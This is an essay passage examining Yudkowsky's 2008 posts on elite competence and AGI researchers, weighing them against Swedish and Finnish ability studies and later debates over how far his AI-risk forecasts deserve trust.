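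Yudkowsky answered Hanson the next day, in the comments on *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He granted that he might be judging intelligence by the same cues that hedge funds and universities use, in which case his agreement with them would prove little. But he said that the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Sebastian Thrun could not have faked the mathematics they discussed with him, and that Jurvetson could not have faked a good argument from biology. He had also met socially awkward people who seemed mathematically gifted, and he did not rate them low. An interviewer who distrusts personal impressions can use a candidate's grades instead, but Yudkowsky said he had no such alternative and would not discard his judgement without one.

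Earlier in the same thread, the commenter Ben G suggested that Yudkowsky might rate most highly the people who were good at his own kind of thinking, and might miss other kinds. The example of Brooks partly answers this, since Yudkowsky rated him highly while rejecting his approach to AI. But Brooks is also the best example for Hanson's argument, because Yudkowsky could not name one thing Brooks had said that impressed him.

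Jurvetson's rebuttal is better evidence, but its value depends on who got into the room. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two possible explanations of how people reach the elite, ability and sparkle, and that they start out equally likely. If 90 per cent of the elite sparkle under either explanation, meeting someone who sparkles leaves the odds even. Now suppose that a member of the elite has a 50 per cent chance of producing a good technical rebuttal if ability is what gets people in, and a 10 per cent chance if sparkle is. After one such rebuttal, the probability that ability is the explanation is

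(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5/6.

So Yudkowsky was right that some performances count for more than others. But if the hosts invite only people who can produce such a rebuttal, every guest will be able to, whether ability or sparkle gets people into the wider elite, and the probability of the ability explanation falls back to 1/2. A weaker filter lowers the probability by less. If hosts are nine times as likely to invite someone who can produce such a rebuttal as someone who cannot, the share of guests who can is 90 per cent under the ability explanation and 50 per cent under the sparkle explanation. The probability is then 9/14, or about 64 per cent. Yudkowsky had admitted in the post that his sample was filtered, but he did not account for this in his reply to Hanson.

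### What ability tests show

A standard much like an interviewer's grades did exist for executives. Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service at 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, linked the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to their later careers. About 26,000 of these men headed a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The military measured cognitive ability with tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists graded "noncognitive ability", mainly from an interview, and gave higher marks to men who were outgoing, independent, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and each point is about half a standard deviation. The men took the tests before their careers began, so running a company cannot have raised their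 scores.

| Average for each group | Cognitive ability | Noncognitive ability | Height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.15 | 5.09 | 179.1 |
| Heads of small companies | 6.02 | 6.14 | 180.3 |
| Heads of large companies | 7.16 | 7.36 | 183.5 |
| Doctors | 7.49 | 6.37 | 181.0 |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6.13 | 180.7 |
| Engineers | 7.11 | 5.89 | 180.5 |
| Finance professionals | 6.32 | 6.21 | 180.7 |

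Adams and colleagues define a large company as one with assets above 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion, and their sample has only 148 men who ran one. Still, the scores clearly support the claim that people at the top are more able on average. The median head of a large company had a higher cognitive score than 83 per cent of men and a higher noncognitive score than 92 per cent. When the two scores were combined with height, each weighted by how well it predicted who would become a chief executive, the median head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent.

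The evidence is weaker for the claim that the gap is large, at least for intelligence. Heads of large companies averaged about one standard deviation above other men, or 15 points on the usual IQ scale, and fewer than a fifth were in the top 5 per cent. They scored about the same as engineers and below doctors. Heads of small companies, who ran most of the firms, scored well below engineers. Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the ordinary chief executive is cleverer than the ordinary scientist. The study has no separate figures for scientists, but its results make this hard to believe.

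Such abilities are also not scarce. A reader in 2008 asked how many equally intelligent people were working outside the elite. In Sweden, more than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. Of those whose occupations were known, about 18,000 were corporate managers, more than 100 times the number of men who ran large companies. Yudkowsky could answer that few of these men can function without recourse, an ability the military did not test directly. Adams and colleagues thought that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient, and that experience, connections and luck may account for some of the rest.

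The noncognitive scores fit Yudkowsky's account better. Chief executives differ most from other professionals on these scores, which reflect qualities such as independence and readiness to take responsibility that resemble his description of the executive. He may therefore have noticed a real difference and partly mistaken it for intelligence. But the scores come from a psychologist's interview, which is also a judgement of how someone comes across, so Hanson's objection applies to them too. Adams and colleagues also estimated that an extra centimetre of height improves a man's chances of becoming a chief executive as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

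Hanson had asked whether elites are more productive, and the Swedish data provide little evidence that they are. Among chief executives who changed companies, the three traits explained almost none of the differences in how they ran those companies. The traits also accounted for only about a tenth of the pay premium for heads of large companies.

Yudkowsky's remark that "large amounts of money seem to attract smart people" also has little support. Finance professionals in the Swedish data earned more on average than doctors, lawyers or engineers but had lower cognitive scores. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg examined the long rise in financial pay using Swedish ability data and American data, and found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, on average or at the top. However, hedge-fund managers are a small part of the industry and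 may be exceptions.

Researchers have since tested whether cognitive ability keeps rising with earnings at the very top, though they did not measure the liveliness Yudkowsky described. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the conscription test. Cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between jobs such as doctor, professor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to cognitive ability.

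That top 1 per cent includes only about 590 men, as the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) pointed out, and they may not have reached their peak earnings. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

The plateau did not appear in Finland. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) compared men's scores on the Finnish military's tests with their average earnings at ages 35 to 45, the same ages as in the Swedish study. Its strictest sample had 336,000 men. Average ability was roughly flat up to the 40th percentile of earnings and then rose increasingly steeply. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of cognitive ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Noncognitive scores followed a similar curve. Terviö could not explain the difference from Sweden.

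Terviö then extended the comparison to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the curve was again steepest at the top, and men with the lowest scores were almost absent there. The top 1 per cent scored one standard deviation above median earners. This gap is close to the Swedish figures, so the dispute is mainly about the last few percentiles, where the newer work makes it more likely that ability keeps rising with earnings. High earners are a much broader group than the people Yudkowsky met, and none of these studies compared famous scientists with ordinary ones.

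None of these researchers measured happiness. The closest they came was the Swedish interview, in which psychologists assessed 18-year-olds for emotional stability and "psychological energy". Future chief executives did well in it, which suggests that some of their liveliness came before their status. The interview doesn't show whether they were happier than other people once they reached the top, and Yudkowsky's only evidence on that was the mood of the gatherings he attended.

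## How the posts have been read since 2008

Later lists of Yudkowsky's Coming of Age series omit "Competent Elites". The post's footer places it in the series, between "The Level Above Mine" and "Above-Average AI Scientists". But the LessWrong Wiki's list of eleven posts omits both "Competent Elites" and "Above-Average AI Scientists". In 2015 the Institute collected Yudkowsky's posts in a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, whose contents list omits the same two posts and adds "Beyond the Reach of God", an essay about a universe that does nothing to protect people. Neither list includes an explanation for these differences.

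The editors may have dropped the two posts because they are mostly about other people, while the book introduces the series as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief" from the author's own history. But much of "The Level Above Mine", which they kept, is about other people too. The editors may also have found the two posts needlessly offensive. Yudkowsky opened both by warning off anyone who had disliked what came before.

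In September 2012, LessWrong readers reached the posts while rereading Yudkowsky's old writings in order. One reader raised the familiar objections that he had judged the elite by people who chose to come and listen to him, and that he might have mistaken charisma for ability. The reader still thought he was right overall and only tended to exaggerate. Another passed on a remark by an acquaintance from the Middle East, who thought that people needed competence to reach the top in America but could often rely on family connections elsewhere. If that is true, Yudkowsky's observation may apply less well in other countries, even if it is accurate about American technology companies.

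### Whether elites can be trusted with AI

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, asked LessWrong's readers whether the world's decision-makers would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special help. He had reasons to doubt it. Otherwise clever people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had believed AI was close had not taken safety seriously. Elites had mishandled the Iraq War, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis. AI might also arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

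He set against this an argument for hope, and credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk.

1. If there are visible signs that AI is coming, elites will probably take safety measures. They have done so against asteroids, and selfish people have a clearer interest in safe AI than in cutting emissions.
2. There will probably be visible signs, because performance in fields such as vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly.
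3. If elites take safety measures, things will go well. Leaders can find the best experts by simple marks such as Nobel prizes, and early AIs can help to make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser was not much reassured, because he thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that there was more than a 10 per cent chance of no visible signs, and that any safety measures would be inadequate. "Competent Elites" does not answer these doubts. An able leader may understand a warning sooner, but still needs a reason to act on it and a safety measure that works.

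Yudkowsky returned to the problem in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which describes three ways able people can produce bad results. Decision-makers may gain nothing by deciding well, they may be unable to tell which of their advisers knows the answer, or a system may be broken in so many places that nobody can improve it alone. One of his main examples is the Bank of Japan. He thought its tight monetary policy had cost the country enormous sums, while the officials responsible did not bear the loss.

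The book is compatible with the 2008 post, since a central bank can be full of brilliant people and still have bad incentives, but it explains leaders' blunders differently. In 2008 Yudkowsky mainly blamed the limits of human ability, which implies that cleverer leaders would make fewer blunders. If the trouble lies in incentives, cleverer leaders would change little. The book and the post are also in some tension over how to compare people. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Institute, later cited the book to argue against treating all differences in ability as one status hierarchy. Yudkowsky had come close to doing that in 2008, when he put investors, members of Congress and a roboticist on a single scale.

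### The self-criticism as evidence about its author

Bensinger was taking part in a long argument about whether Yudkowsky's past should affect how far people trust him now. In April 2022 Yudkowsky, who thought humanity would almost certainly lose to AI, had published an essay proposing that it aim to "die with dignity". He meant that people should keep improving their slim odds, but the essay frightened many readers, including some in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In June, Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than they defer to other intelligent people who have studied it at length, and offered six cases in support.

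1. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
2. In 2001 he thought that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
3. In a debate with Robin Hanson that began late in 2008, he expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and build an AI that would quickly transform the world.
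4. By the early 2010s he was treating the arguments for an AI catastrophe as close to decisive, although they had important gaps.
5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about consistent choice to predict how advanced AIs will behave.
6. He had never publicly taken this record into account.

The last charge depends on how one reads the Coming of Age posts. Garfinkel knew of them, but he took them as an account of why Yudkowsky had been so slow to fear AI. He thought they did not address the habit of making dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. Bensinger answered by listing the posts' titles and asking which mistake Yudkowsky had yet to write about. Garfinkel had already said he was looking for a statement that Yudkowsky had spent years on an imminent nanotechnological disaster, had been wrong about it, and had learned something that he now applied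 to AI.

Garfinkel is largely right about what the posts cover, but they appeared in 2008 and could hardly have dealt with the failure of a forecast for 2010. Their diagnosis also applies beyond AI safety. Yudkowsky admitted that he had let admiration and contempt settle questions of fact and had held informal reasoning to low standards, and both faults can spoil a forecast. So the useful test is whether his forecasts became more careful after he described these faults.

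Yudkowsky's critics and defenders mostly argued about his youth. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay and said that as a schoolboy he had thought any given nuclear power plant quite likely to explode in a given year. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel replied that twenty is not very young. He argued that few people of that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then devote years to preventing it, and that the old forecast closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was now making about AI. Bensinger agreed that this was unusual but thought it did Yudkowsky credit, because most people with alarming beliefs do nothing about them. That is a reason to admire Yudkowsky's initiative, but it is little evidence of his accuracy.

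A reader pointed out that disowning a forecast does not remove it from the record. Habryka answered that someone who visibly learns from a mistake deserves more trust than someone who would make it again. Both are right, so the debate with Hanson is better evidence than anything from 1999. Yudkowsky was 29 when that debate began, within about two months of the Coming of Age posts.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments in that debate was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind need not be long. Garfinkel granted that about ten million lines of code might be enough to train a program with a person's abilities. But he noted that the program might still need enormous computing power to run or to learn, in which case a clever team in a basement would fail. He also thought Yudkowsky's forecast of the economic effects was too extreme for a claim with so little support.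 Hanson had asked about growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky had answered that this did not sound right except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology, and that it might take some years to bring the AI to the critical point.

Others in the thread disagreed about who had won. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought events had looked more like Hanson's predictions, with gradual progress spread among many groups, although Hanson's dates looked bad. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought the opposite, arguing that general-purpose programs a few dozen lines long had replaced specialised ones in many fields, much as Yudkowsky would have expected and Hanson would not. Bensinger also sided with Yudkowsky but conceded that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much computing an AGI would need and had not foreseen the success of deep learning, the method behind today's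 AI. So Yudkowsky was partly right that the code would be simple but wrong about the basement, since the leading systems have come from organisations that could pay for vast amounts of computing.

Writing the Coming of Age posts evidently did not make Yudkowsky a cautious forecaster. Readers also brought up his claim, from the same year, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is obviously true. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event is real, each in its own branch of the world. Christiano thought this a reasonable view, and another commenter, a former physicist, shared Yudkowsky's certainty. But Christiano objected to Yudkowsky comparing it with the knowledge that the Earth goes round the Sun, because that knowledge would survive even if current physics turned out to be deeply mistaken.

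#### The two omitted posts as a defence

Bensinger quoted "Competent Elites" and "Above-Average AI Scientists" to explain why the early plans were so bold, a use that Yudkowsky had not suggested. The young Yudkowsky had a low opinion of people at the top of business and science and a lower one of academic AI. Outdoing a competitive market is very hard, but a newcomer may get far in a small field that attracts little talent. Someone who saw AI that way could sensibly try ideas that established researchers ignored. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky had since raised his opinion of elites, though on some important points he still rated them lower than many effective altruists did.

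This makes the early confidence easier to understand, but Yudkowsky corrected only part of the error. "Competent Elites" revised his low opinion of executives, but "Above-Average AI Scientists" kept his low opinion of AGI researchers. He therefore still believed that a small group could overtake the field, and this view reappeared in his debate with Hanson.

A commenter in the thread also cited a December 1998 exchange on the Extropians list that the 2008 account leaves out. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should choose its own morality, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally, an idea now known as the orthogonality thesis. The objections Yudkowsky recalled in 2008 had sounded to him like put-downs of intelligence, but Bostrom was a friendly and well-informed critic who gave him the correct objection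 four years before he gave up the view. Gwern remembered many people making the same mistake, even on a later mailing list for people unusually alarmed about AI, where many assumed that any AI would automatically be friendly, so the error was less peculiar to Yudkowsky than his childhood story suggests.

#### What Garfinkel conceded

Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start. One reader compared his selection to hiring an investigator to list every bad thing a widely admired woman had done. The list would not show that she was worse than people thought, because they never expected her to be perfect. In a follow-up, Garfinkel said he had found the material while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had chosen the beliefs that first came to mind as guiding each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He conceded that the post did too little to support its conclusion about deference,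 but still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Garfinkel was also prepared to drop the example of coherence arguments. He had relied on Rohin Shah's criticism of them, but Shah explained that this criticism was narrower than Garfinkel had made it sound. Shah rejected the inference that an intelligent AI must look like a maximiser of some utility function and will therefore seek power. He had more sympathy for the argument that, because people build AIs to achieve things, the AIs may well work by combining beliefs with goals, and bad goals could then be fatal. Shah said that Yudkowsky might have had this argument in mind and compressed it badly.

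The AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed the conclusion itself. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that careful people often have a clean one because they never said anything bold. In his view, people should look to Yudkowsky for which ideas to take seriously and discount his probabilities. Garfinkel replied that originality is a different virtue from giving reliable probabilities, and that by 2022 effective altruists already took AI risk seriously and needed to know how large it was.

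Shah showed that the value of work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity depends on the probability of doom from AI, because the work is useful only if AI does not wipe out humanity first. At a 50 per cent chance of doom, the work keeps half its value. At 95 per cent it keeps a twentieth, and at 99.99 per cent, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, it keeps one part in 10,000. Ngo proposed giving each outlook a share of the resources and letting its supporters spend them on what they consider most important, so that nobody's probability governs every decision. That reduces the problem, but someone still has to set the shares, and a person's record is one of the few things an outsider can use to do it.

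Yudkowsky had no time to review Garfinkel's draft, but he had partly addressed the matter in an earlier essay. It recounts how Muehlhauser brought up the AI forecasts of "a certain teenaged futurist", Yudkowsky himself. In 1999 Yudkowsky had given 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. In the essay, he preferred not to argue from this example. He disliked people who fail at something and then assume that nobody could have done better, and disliked even more those who change their minds at 22 and pose as mature from then on. Habryka took the passage as an admission that Yudkowsky had not known about cognitive biases or the value of putting probabilities on a range of dates. Another reader objected that Hanson had been writing about bets on scientific theories since 1990. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought the AI date was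 to his credit, because in 1999 almost everyone else would have put the chance of AGI in the 2020s near zero. AI progress since then has strengthened that defence, but it doesn't support his forecast of a nanotechnological war.

#### Philosophy and hero-worship

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead described Yudkowsky's outlook as "deep atheism", a basic mistrust of Nature, which does not care what happens to anyone, and of intelligence on its own, which can serve any goal. On this reading, Yudkowsky revised his estimate of a risk in late 2002 and also stopped trusting intelligence to be good and the future to be safe. Such a stance cannot be proved wrong the way a forecast can. But someone who starts from mistrust will tend to expect the worst from any powerful new thing, so Carlsmith's reading may show how the tendency that Garfinkel saw in the forecasts looks to someone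 who has it.

Carla Zoe Cremer linked to "The Level Above Mine" in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020) while criticising effective altruism for conformity and too much trust in its leaders. Yudkowsky wrote the post to lower his opinion of himself, but he did so by ranking minds, and a reader who accepts the ranking may defer to whoever ranks higher.

### The forecast about AI researchers

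In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky warned that if a breakthrough "repopulates the field with Norvig-class minds", nobody could use the people working on AGI in 2008 to judge how well future researchers would understand AI safety. During the 2012 rereading, one reader suggested trying to work out what such a breakthrough might be. It turned out to be deep learning, which was about to transform AI, so readers can now check Yudkowsky's forecast.

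People of that calibre now lead the field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, both won Nobel prizes in 2024. Peter Norvig co-wrote a 2023 essay arguing that AGI had already arrived. These researchers disagree about the danger. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though Hassabis continues to build the technology. LeCun has dismissed such fears. Muehlhauser's hopeful argument relied on leaders being able to find the best opinion by looking for Nobel prizes. Leaders who tried this would find serious concern about AI, but no agreement on whether to stop building it.

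The forecast was therefore correct but modest, since Yudkowsky said only that one could not extrapolate. The post's lower opinion of the people already in the field looks less accurate. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008, came from the small AGI field. Yudkowsky had allowed for exceptions, and Legg may have been one, but one exception can matter more than the average when a single company changes the direction of a field.

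Yudkowsky also wrote that individual AGI researchers were not dangerous but "the mob of them" was, because its members could share their lucky successes and so produce an AI that nobody precisely controlled. A commenter called James expected AGI to come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine, with no need for a precise theory. Together, these two views came closer to what happened than Yudkowsky's picture of AI being built in a basement, because companies have improved their systems step by step, using methods whose success nobody can fully explain.

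In 2008 Yudkowsky said he did not panic when another project promised general intelligence in five years. By March 2023 he was calling for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. His opinion of researchers' grasp of safety had not improved. In 2022 he wrote that the field needed people who could have produced his list of dangers "from scratch without anybody else prompting" them, and he thought there were too few. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, compared AI engineers to alchemists, who can get results without understanding what they are doing. They thought talent does not solve this problem because the knowledge does not yet exist. They placed more hope in political leaders, whom Yudkowsky had ranked below chief executives in 2008, and argued that governments could agree to such a halt, as they had managed to avoid nuclear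 war.

Readers still cite the old post in arguments about AI. In August 2025, two LessWrong commenters linked to it, one of them under an interview with the technology reporter Cade Metz.
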